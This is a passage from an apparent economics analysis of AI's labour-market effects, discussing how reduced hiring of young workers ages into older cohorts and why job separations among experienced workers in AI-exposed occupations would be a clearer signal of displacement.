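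If the shortage spreads to older workers, it will be ambiguous too, because it could happen even if AI never does a task that needs experience. Someone who was 23 in late 2022 turns 27 in late 2026, so when firms hire fewer young workers, there are later fewer workers in the next age group, and then in the one after it. The payroll data already show employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in the most exposed jobs about 5 to 7 points behind the least exposed, though only the larger figure is statistically clear. Some of that gap could come from the smaller group of young hires getting older.

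Separations, meaning workers leaving or losing their jobs, would be more informative. If firms began dismissing 30-year-old analysts, or stopped replacing those who left, while their competitors' demand for analysts held up, neither ageing nor an earlier cut in graduate hiring could explain it. For now, separations among experienced workers in exposed jobs are less frequent than in 2022. A lasting division of work between people and AI would produce this pattern, but Leicht also expects it in the years before mass displacement begins.
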